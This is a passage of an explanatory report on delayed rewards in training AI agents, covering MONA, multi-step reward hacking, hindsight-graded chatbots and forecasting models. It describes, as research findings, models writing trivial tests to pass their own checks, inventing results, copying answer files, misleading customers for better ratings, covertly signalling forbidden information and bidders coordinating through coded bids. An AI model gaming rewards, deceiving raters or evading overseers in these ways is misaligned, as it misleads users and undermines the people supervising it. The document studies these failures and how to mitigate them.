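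*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives the exact condition under which step rewards are safe: at every point in a task, any action that maximises the total of the remaining step rewards must also maximise the final outcome. If the step rewards rank a worse action highest, an agent that follows them perfectly does worse on the task. A tie for highest between a better and a worse action can have the same effect, because the agent then has no reason to choose the better one.

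Step scores that consider only the latest event can easily break this condition. Suppose a coding agent's test has just failed. A grader given only the failure might reward the agent for reading the error log, even if it had read the same log two steps earlier. Wu and colleagues tested the idea with agents that had to identify a hidden target by choosing among tools, a task simple enough to calculate the best choice at each point. Agents trained on outcomes learned different habits from those trained on step rewards, and the agents' choices moved closer to the best ones when the researchers brought the step rewards closer to the true value of each action.

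The condition is hard to check in real work because you would need to know which actions are best. It also describes only an agent that has learned its reward perfectly. An imperfect step reward may still be better than an outcome reward that the agent almost never earns.

None of this helps if the final outcome is a poor measure. In the opening software example, an agent that earns its reward by hiding faults would learn this faster if accurate step rewards credited each useful part of the concealment. Potential-based shaping would also preserve that policy, because it leaves the best policy unchanged even if the designer doesn't want it. To remove the incentive, the developer has to change what the agent is optimising, for example by rewarding each step based on an overseer's approval, regardless of the outcome.

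## Does training over a longer horizon invite more elaborate reward hacking?

In small experiments, models trained over a long optimisation horizon learned hacks that earned reward only after several steps, while models that got credit only for their next step did not. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for large agents on long tasks. Trained models tend to cheat more on longer tasks, but the training horizon may not be the reason.

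### Hacks that take several steps

In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief because people rate agreement highly. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to earn a high total reward.

The opening software example becomes a multi-step hack if the agent suppresses error messages in one step and applies the quick patch in another. Suppressing the messages earns no reward by itself, but it raises the expected reward for the patch from 0.57 to 0.90. Ordinary training credits this 0.33 gain to the step that suppressed the messages, so the agent learns to suppress them.

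Multi-step hacks can be harder to catch because each step may look harmless and an early step can disable the check on a later one. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which doesn't work if nobody spots it.

### Crediting only the next step

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) aims to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks without anyone having to detect them. Ordinary training aims at the return, the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come. MONA instead teaches the agent to maximise

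R₁ + F₁,

where R₁ is the immediate reward and F₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer. It would get credit for suppressing error messages only if the overseer thought that was a good idea.

A process reward model also scores each step, but ordinary training adds up the scores, so an early action gets credit for any high scores it leads to later, including undeserved ones.

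Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out what the agent has a reason to influence. The agent has a control incentive over anything through which its action can affect the total that training maximises. Ordinary training gives it a control incentive over every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the next state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Under MONA, the agent therefore gains nothing from preparing a hack that would only raise later rewards, but it can still gain from misleading the overseer now.

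A developer can also choose a horizon in between by counting rewards for the next few steps and then adding the overseer's judgement. Rewards beyond the cut-off then get no weight, whereas discounting only shrinks them, so a hack with a very large reward could still be worth preparing under discounting.

### A model that writes its own tests

In the main experiment with a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved each short programming problem in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini marked the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code earned up to 1 point for passing the model's own tests and lost points for length.

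The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA, using ten random seeds for each. Both methods used the same rewards, and the marks for the tests served as the overseer's approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward the code earned later.

Ordinary training produced higher scores on the measured reward but lower scores on good held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, the model was writing trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. The model tried such hacks during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

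Grading each step did not prevent the hack, because ten copies of a trivial test all count as correct. MONA prevented it with the same imperfect grades, because easy tests no longer earned extra reward for the test-writing step.

The set-up made the hack unusually attractive. The length penalty was typically between 0.2 and 1.0 points, so writing trivial tests that allowed very short code could raise the model's reward by almost as much as passing every test. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. A long horizon can reinforce a hack only if the model tries it, and in early versions of the experiment the model tried so rarely that both methods produced safe behaviour.

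In a simulated loan-approval task, ordinary training taught the model to use information it was supposed to ignore, but MONA did not. An auction experiment was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried to coordinate, sometimes with coded opening bids, but ended up competing normally, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that long episodes, with two agents learning at once, made the scheme too hard to learn. Late rewards make it hard to assign credit for hacks as well as for useful work.

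### Changing the horizon

The clearest evidence on horizon length comes from a much simpler task. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

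An attempt lasts at most 50 moves, so the penalties for moving total at most 0.50, while the second box is worth 1. An agent that counts all its future rewards therefore gains from the hack whenever it has time to finish it. If an agent's horizon ends before the second box drops, the reward for that box gives it no reason to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues tried horizons from one move up to the full attempt. They based the approval on how well an agent doing the task properly would perform from each position, then added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-move horizon did the task as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

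The safe range of horizons therefore depends on both the overseer and the hack. A poor overseer raises the shortest horizon that works, while an easy hack lowers the longest one that is safe. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, longer horizons became safe. A developer usually would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

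MONA also removed a hack the agent had already learned. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA taught the agent to do the task properly, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack. But the approval in these tests came from a calculation that already included the right way to do the task, and most real overseers couldn't provide that.

### Approval based on outcomes

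An overseer could often judge an action better by waiting to see what it led to. Farquhar and colleagues found that waiting can bring back multi-step hacking, even if the agent optimises only its next step. In the loan task, they had a frozen model, which training did not change, finish each attempt, and used the result as approval for the first step. The agent quickly learned to take a first step that led the frozen model to complete the hack.

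A slow overseer need not invite more elaborate reward hacking. A research team could spend a month studying a proposed action before approving it, making the settlement delay a month. As long as the team judged only the plan, the agent could not earn approval by tampering with what happened during that month.

More accurate predictions can also lead to reward hacking. If the overseer asks a prediction market how high a score an action will lead to, traders who realise that the action sets up a hack will predict a high score. The overseer may then approve the action without knowing why the predicted score is high.

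MONA therefore conflicts with the main reason human contracts have long settlement delays, which is to wait for outcomes because early judgements are unreliable. Researchers disagree about whether graders should see consequences at all.

### What a short horizon costs

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its steps as useful. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

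The loss can be large even in a simple task. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard route, an overseer who expected the agent to finish at random would rate the easy route at 0.70 and the hard one at 0.33. A myopic agent would take the easy route and succeed 70% of the time. With ordinary training on outcomes, the agent could learn that the hard route always succeeds with the right finish.

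A better overseer reduces this loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval reflects how well the best policy would do after each action. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do, MONA performs at least as well as the expert, because each action it selects is the best one if the expert takes over afterwards. Both proofs assume accurate approval and perfect optimisation.

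In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath tried a less ideal overseer on the grid task. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to the hack. The approval was the first classifier's prediction minus the second's.

| Training on the grid task | Hacked | Did the task as intended |
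|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results the original researchers released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the original experiment that used no neural network.

The best run with learned approval avoided hacking but lost nearly all of the useful performance. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task has little chance to hack it, so longer training could lead to good work or to hacking. Most of Heath's settings also used a single random seed. The classifiers needed examples of the hack, and a developer who had those could penalise the hack directly, so the experiment does not yet test MONA against hacks that nobody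 can recognise.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the model could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A step that consists of a full day of unsupervised work leaves room for elaborate cheating.

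In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes myopic training with approval among its methods against reward hacking, and notes the loss in performance. It says that researchers had not tested most of the proposals in frontier AI systems, and calls this method a notable exception. But the language-model tests of MONA had only two steps per attempt.

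### Can a myopically trained model still plan?

Farquhar and colleagues also discuss an objection by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model may learn to plan ahead even if its training is myopic. If approval depends on an action's long-term effects, the model can earn more approval by predicting those effects. Planning would then help it for much the same reason as it does under ordinary training.

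Ngo also pointed out that a developer can convert any approval score F into an ordinary reward that favours the same actions:

reward = F(this action) − γ × F(best next action).

An agent that learned this reward perfectly over the full horizon would prefer the same actions as a myopic agent that learned F, so a short horizon can't make a bad approval score safe.

Defenders of myopic training reply that people's mistakes are less dangerous when they judge actions than when they score results. An agent rewarded for collecting berries gets the reward even if it steals them, whereas a person who has to approve each action can refuse the theft. This argument is persuasive when the overseer can recognise the theft as it begins, but weaker when each step looks innocent or the agent is good at misleading the overseer.

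Ngo was also concerned about the extra work for the overseer. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under ordinary training, the developer can wait for the reply and then give a reward, which training credits to the email. Under myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email before a reply arrives.

The MONA paper acknowledges that the method removes an incentive without guaranteeing safe behaviour. An agent may still carry out a multi-step hack by accident if the preparatory step happens to be rewarded immediately. A longer horizon also does not always raise the total reward. The researchers construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They think accidental hacks are much less dangerous than hacks that training searches for, which seems reasonable but is hard to test in such small settings.

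### Do agents cheat more on longer tasks?

A direct test would be to train the same large agent on the same tasks with different optimisation horizons and count the hacks. No published study appears to have done this. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves training over several turns to future work, but suggests that hacking may become more pronounced on longer tasks. Most of the available evidence comes from models that have already been trained.

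*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on chains of up to seven linked tasks, such as cleaning data and then training a model on it. The models could cheat, for example by inventing the results of a resource-intensive step. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth step was also the first that the models couldn't check for themselves, so the jump may reflect the kind of step more than the number of steps. Each model attempted only five chains of each length.

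The increase was steeper in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning to reason. Across the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training. But the two models differ in all their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, let alone the effect of its horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, although Anthropic also trained them with reinforcement learning.

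All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, in which a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Longer honest work makes a shortcut more attractive, and the shortcut can take very few steps. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a file that contained the answers and copied them in two tool calls, instead of the roughly eight an honest solution took. Shortening the optimisation horizon might do little to prevent such a short cheat, but the same model solved the task honestly once it couldn't open the file. Across all the models, restricting access to files and tightening the checks cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the success rate.

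Size had a similar effect in programming tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, the largest of them an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined them. The researchers measured how much worse each program did on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

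Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but much of it may come from a lack of skill. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but not together, and weaker models had larger gaps. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set cut the gap for a database program from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points for a compiler.

Deliberate cheating was rare. In one case, an agent told to write a compiler stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run selected the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

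A long run also gives a model more chances to discover a cheat and then repeat it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes runs of ten Wordle games in which models could find the hidden solution. Two of the five models never cheated, but the other three often started only after several games, and once they had cheated, they almost always did so again.

This pattern can raise the rate of cheating even if the model is no more inclined to look for a cheat in a long run. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of discovering the cheat in each game, and once it does, uses it in that game and every later game in the run. On average, it will cheat in 5% of games when each run has one game, but in 24% when each run has ten. A developer who then trained the model on rewards from the longer runs would give it many more examples of successful cheating to learn from.

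## What happens when a model is graded after the consequences are known?

People who rate a model before they know the consequences can reward it for raising false hopes. In a simulated shop, chatbots trained on such ratings left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Showing customers what they had really bought before they gave a rating turned that loss into a small gain. Language models have also become better forecasters by learning from real events that settled days or weeks later. In all these cases the model had little or no power over the outcome, and there is much less evidence about models that have more.

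### Why immediate ratings reward optimism

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. Raters usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends. But the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it, so the rater has to predict the outcome, largely from what the chatbot has just said.

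Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate two ways of valuing a conversation:

- **Foresight value:** the utility a person expects, given what they believe after the conversation.
- **Hindsight value:** the utility to expect, given a separate prediction of what will really happen.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the person believe something false. If the separate prediction ignores what the chatbot said, the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by leading the person to a better choice.

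Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) uses a language model to simulate what the person does next and how it turns out. The rater sees the simulated result before giving a rating. Because the settlement delay is simulated, nobody has to wait for real consequences.

The simulation can stop after a finite number of steps, N. The error in comparing two policies is then at most γᴺ⁺¹ times the largest possible difference between them. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 31% after ten steps and 0.5% after 50. The bound shrinks this fast only because discounting gives late consequences so little weight.

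### The shopping experiment

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. It could see each product's price and eight features. The customer needed one particular feature and had to ask about it. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

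If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, a customer who buys it scores 1, and one who buys another 8K television for $1,860 scores 0.77. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although the information it had did not specify that television's resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television.

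The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons, each between two shops. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcome, and chose the better shop. The customer found out about the product they had bought under partial hindsight, and about the other products too under full hindsight. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

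| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. The last row suggests that a simulation can be fairly inaccurate and still help, as long as the chatbot can't influence it.

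With partial hindsight, the chatbot could still mislead customers without getting a lower rating for it. It told one customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought a suitable dishwasher and never learned about the cheaper one, so the later rating couldn't reflect the false claim. With full hindsight, satisfaction aligned with utility.

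Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. Immediately after choosing a product, people rated the two chatbots about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. With the first chatbot, 64% of people regretted their purchase, compared with 23% with the second.

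These were pretend purchases, and the chatbots had learned entirely from simulated customers and outcomes. The simulated customers seem to have been realistic enough for this task. In a separate check on ten scenarios, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time. But it would be much harder to simulate whether a course will help someone's career than whether a television has 8K resolution, and a wrong simulation would train the chatbot to give wrong advice.

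### Should graders see the outcome?

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, discuss RLHS but recommend keeping graders from seeing outcomes when future systems surpass humans. They would deal with misleading answers by making graders better at spotting them. They worry that a grader who sees a good result will reward whatever produced it, as happened with outcome-based approval in their loan task. There the agent signaled the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model detected the signal.

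They rank ways of judging an action by how much each depends on what really happens. They think the safest is for the overseer to predict how he or she would finish the task. It is riskier for the overseer to finish it in a simulator and grade the result, which is close to what RLHS does with its simulated customer. In the method that depends most on real outcomes, the agent finishes the task in the real world and the overseer grades the final reward, which amounts to ordinary training. They expect measured performance to improve as safety gets worse.

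The two groups are mostly worried about different failures. In the opening software example, an agent could mislead a reviewer about its work or tamper with the later record:

| What the agent does | Reviewer judges the change today | Reviewer judges the record on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a quick patch as a durable fix | May believe it and approve | Sees the faults |
| Suppresses the error messages | May notice and object | Sees a clean record and approves |

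Grading in hindsight worked in the shop because the chatbot couldn't change a television's resolution after selling it. If the chatbot also handled complaints, it could raise its later ratings by persuading disappointed customers that 8K makes no difference. A developer could reduce that risk by showing graders the product's specifications instead of the customer's later opinion.

Neither group tested both failures in the same task. Liang and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they confirmed with real people that immediate ratings can mislead. The evidence that outcome-based approval brings back tampering comes from a single two-step task, but the same reasoning applies whenever an agent can influence what the grader will see.

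### Learning from events that have already happened

Real events offer outcomes that nobody has to simulate. *Future-as-Label* describes training a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, business and other news. The model read only articles published before a cut-off date and then stated a probability p. Its reward was the log score:

reward = log p if the event happened, and log(1 − p) if it didn't.

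This rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, a forecast of 50% scores −0.69, and a forecast of 99% scores −1.39. The 99% forecast does so badly because it scores −4.61 whenever the event doesn't happen.

The researchers tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. A related model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Training also brought the model's probabilities much closer to how often events happened.

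All the training events had already happened, so the developers could limit each forecast to information available at the cut-off date and look up the answer in later news. The settlement delay of days or weeks therefore added almost no time to training.

This works only if the developers hide the outcome from the model until it has made its forecast. An article with the wrong date can reveal the outcome, and so can the model's original training data. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) warns that such leaks can make a forecaster look better than it is. To limit them, *Future-as-Label* trained the model on events that resolved after its original training data ended, and tested it only on forecasts from a later period.

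### Waiting for tomorrow's answers

A live system avoids most leaks because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. Han and colleagues built FutureWorld, the system behind the earlier question about the temperature in Dallas. Each day it collects about 2,000 possible questions from 72 websites and keeps 500. The agent attempts each question four times, searching the web at least once per attempt.

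The next evening, FutureWorld fills in the rewards and trains on the stored attempts. The reward is the negative squared error, so a forecast of 80% gets −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. Training adjusts how the model searches and reasons, but skips the text of the web pages it read, since the model didn't write that text.

The researchers trained three small models for eight days, then tested every day's version of each model on the same 500 questions, all on the same day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training went on, and the improvement can't have come from an easier batch of questions. The trained agents also did better on a separate set of questions that included multiple-choice and numerical answers.

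The experiment shows that models can learn from rewards that arrive a day late. It doesn't show that this is better than learning from old events, because it had no comparison group trained on them. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the right format, since an invalid answer earned the lowest possible reward.

### When the model changes before the answer arrives

Under FutureWorld's schedule, an attempt made at 20:00 on Tuesday enters training at 20:30 on Wednesday. Before then, at 20:30 on Tuesday, the system updates the model with Monday's attempts. Each reward is therefore for an attempt by a version of the model that is one update out of date. With a one-year delay and daily updates, that version would be about 365 updates out of date.

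The basic policy-gradient formula assumes that the current model produced the attempt, which is no longer true if the model has been updated before the reward arrives. The usual correction multiplies the reward signal by the ratio of the attempt's probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. Over a long attempt, this ratio can become tiny. If the current model is 5% less likely to take each of 100 steps, it is only 0.6% as likely to produce the whole attempt, so the late reward barely changes the model.

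Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, considers a developer who has a quick but unreliable grader and a slower, accurate one. The developer trains on the quick grade and then corrects it at the next update after the slow grade arrives. Apart from a factor for the length of the delay, the correction is

ρ × (slow grade − quick grade),

where ρ is the same probability ratio, capped at 1. If the quick grader gave 0.9, the slow one gave 0.2, and the current model is half as likely to take the action, the correction is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −0.35.

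In a tiny problem with three situations and two actions, slow grades arrived 25 updates late on average. Ignoring them left an error of 0.045 in the policy. Waiting for them cut the error to 0.0017 but took 26 times as long. The correction cut it to 0.0009 with no extra time, although the uncertainty is too large to say that it was more accurate than waiting. This test fixed ρ at 1, as if the model hadn't changed, so it shows how much error comes from ignoring late rewards but not how well the method works with an outdated model. Raj has not yet used the method in a full training run of a language model.

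*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that larger models learned useful information from outdated attempts early in training, but that these attempts later made training unstable. The instability came from failed attempts that included text the current model would hardly ever write, because training kept making large adjustments to the words that followed that text.

Forecasting can avoid this problem. The temperature in Dallas is the same whatever a model predicted, so a developer can discard the old forecast, ask the current model the same question and score its answer against the known result. *Future-as-Label* does this with stored news articles. The method is harder to use with an agent that searches the live web, where the answer is now easy to find. It fails for an agent whose actions changed the outcome, because nobody knows what would have happened if the current model had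 acted instead.

### Quick questions crowd out slow ones

A model can learn only from questions that settle before its training ends. Suppose a developer asks equal numbers of one-day and seven-day questions every day for eight days. By day eight, seven batches of one-day questions have settled but only one batch of seven-day questions. The model would have seven times as many one-day questions to learn from as seven-day questions.

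FutureWorld goes further and asks only about the next day. Over five days, an average of 36% of its questions had no usable answer at the scheduled time, and it discarded them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful feedback, since some of the answers would have appeared a day or two later. It could also bias training, because questions about postponed events or with slow official sources are more likely to be discarded, which gives the model less practice with them.

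The bias is worse when one answer settles earlier than the other. Suppose a developer asks 100 questions in January, each about whether an event will happen by the end of the year. Thirty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 15 questions have settled, all as yes. The 70 questions about events that won't happen can't settle as no until the end of December. A model trained in July on the settled questions would learn that such events always happen, when the true rate is 30%.

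*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) guarded against this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. A developer can apply the same rule to training, but then has to wait for the slowest questions. Predicting late answers from early signs, as the surrogate index does for social programmes, would shorten the wait, but the model would then be graded on a proxy again.

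### When bad reasoning gets lucky

A bad forecast can get a better score than a good one even when the outcome is recorded correctly. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a careful forecaster says 70% while a careless one says 95%. The careless forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The careful forecaster would need about 54 such questions to build a lead of two standard errors.

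With enough questions, luck should average out, but a detail of the training method can prevent this. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. With just these two forecasts in a group, scored by squared error, the careless one gets these advantages:

| Result | Chance | Without dividing | With dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 70% | +0.04 | +1 |
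| It doesn't happen | 30% | −0.21 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.03 | +0.40 |

Dividing makes a big loss count no more than a small win, so training favours the careless forecast even though it scores worse on average. Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish. The researchers penalised such text when they trained on a larger set of questions.

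Their most accurate system, which combined seven forecasts for each question, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model. Polymarket's prices at the time scored 0.151. *Future-as-Label* also leaves out the division.

A single outcome may be a poor guide to how well a model reasoned. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 live Polymarket questions. The agents predicted the right result about as often when their reasoning contained errors as when it did not. The sample is small, however, and counting predictions only as right or wrong ignores differences in confidence.

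### Grading the reasoning instead

Chai and colleagues graded their agent against a rubric instead of the outcome. The agent works in segments and ends all but the last by summarising its evidence and current forecast. A judge model that doesn't know the outcome scores each segment on its searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping. A serious fault, such as inventing a fact, earns −1. The agent can be rewarded without waiting for the event, and it gets nothing extra for a lucky guess.

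The researchers used these rewards to train a 35-billion-parameter model that had already learned from examples. They tried both GRPO and PPO, a related method that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. All the tests used real outcomes.

| Brier score | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
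| Then rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market prices | Not reported | 0.134 |

The results are promising but uneven. When the agent worked without segments and received one rubric score for the whole attempt, GRPO still helped, but PPO made almost no difference on ForecastBench and worsened performance on Polymarket. The main comparisons also don't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it isn't clear whether rubrics are a better reward than outcomes.

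Chai and colleagues prove that an ideal rubric, which scores each segment by how much it changes the expected final reward, would be less noisy than an outcome. Training would move in the same direction on average, but luck after a segment would no longer affect its score. Their actual rubric rewards good practice, which may not match that change in expected reward. The rubric also brings back the main weakness of process supervision, because an agent can learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly without forecasting any better. Testing on real outcomes, as they did, is a good way to catch this.

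### When the model can change the outcome

The forecasters in these studies can't influence the events they predict, such as the weather in Dallas, and they don't control the source that reports the outcome. This removes a main way to game the reward, which job-training centres used when they kept trainees in work until week 13. Success in forecasting is therefore weak evidence that late rewards would be safe for agents that run a business or maintain software.

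Agents can still take shortcuts. For example, FutureWorld lets its agents look up prediction markets, so an agent can do well by copying the crowd's forecast. Copying is fine if the developer only wants accurate answers, but it doesn't teach the agent to forecast events that have no market.

Forecasters may also gain influence once people act on their predictions. If a widely trusted model predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Rewarding the model for accuracy would then also reward self-fulfilling predictions. Xu and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the field's unsolved problems.

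By contrast, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) puts agents in charge of buying for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. The agents' choices affect both later results and the evidence about those results. When shelves are empty, nobody records what walk-in shoppers would have bought, so the lost sales don't appear in the data. Restaurants that receive short deliveries order less later, and after three weeks of 10% shortfalls they cut their orders by two-thirds.

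Only three of 16 leading models earned more than a simple fixed buying rule. A closer study of nine models looked at quarters in which customers ordered less because of short deliveries. Agents connected the falling orders with their own short deliveries in 21% of those quarters. They also protected every restaurant's deliveries within three days of noting the connection in only 4% of those quarters, although some models had protected most of the deliveries from early on.

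When the researchers trained a smaller model on an early measure, how well it restocked individual items, its daily scores rose but its 90-day results fell. They then had the model practise from situations saved in earlier runs. On a business it hadn't seen before, with the same instructions, the model then lost more than $10,000 in 8% of quarters, down from 25%. Average profit rose by an estimated $1,489 a quarter, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true gain could be zero.

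The simulator's accounts also limit gaming at the end of the quarter. An agent can't improve its score by filling the warehouse on the last day, because stock that is unlikely to sell before it spoils counts as a loss. If the agent stops serving restaurants near the end, the final score subtracts an estimate of the orders they will no longer place. That estimate covers 28 days, so the score subtracts only four weeks of orders even for a customer who never returns.

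## Which lessons from human contracts carry over to trained agents?

Lessons about measurement carry over from human contracts to trained agents better than lessons about motivation do. Late settlement fails if the agent can influence the record used to judge the outcome, whether the agent is a job-training centre or a language model. Deferred pay and clawbacks work on people who think ahead about their own income, and a developer can't assume that a model thinks ahead about its rewards in a similar way.

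### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract complete if it sets the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts. Designers can't think of everything, each extra term takes effort, and some results are too hard to verify or to build into a reward. For example, when OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, the agent circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

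Human contracts rely partly on outside incentives to cover what they leave out. A worker paid to carry boxes will walk around a vase that her contract doesn't mention, because she expects to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems must learn to predict what a community would condemn and count that as a cost. A language model trained on human writing can probably predict that people would object to the broken vase, but it may still give the objection little weight.

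A payer who can't list everything that might go wrong can also fill the gaps in a contract by waiting to see what does. People sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and expect a third party with better information to settle the details later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a parallel in reward design.

| Mechanism | What matches | What differs | Which way the difference cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
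| Waiting for results | A longer record can separate good work from bad more clearly | People want more pay for waiting. A developer bears the cost in slower, noisier learning | Towards shorter delays, if the developer can run many attempts at once |
| Leaving early | Whoever made the decision may be gone when the result arrives | An executive takes their habits to the next job. A new model version can learn from the old one's attempts | In favour of training, if the developer stored the attempts |
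| Early payments | Both reward a proxy that the agent can game | A provider needs the money to operate. A developer can cancel an early reward later | In favour of training, although a model may try thousands of ways to earn the proxy |
| Late penalties | Both make bad work less rewarding once someone discovers it | A person can foresee the penalty. Training usually has to catch the behaviour first | Against training, unless the model reasons about how it will be graded |
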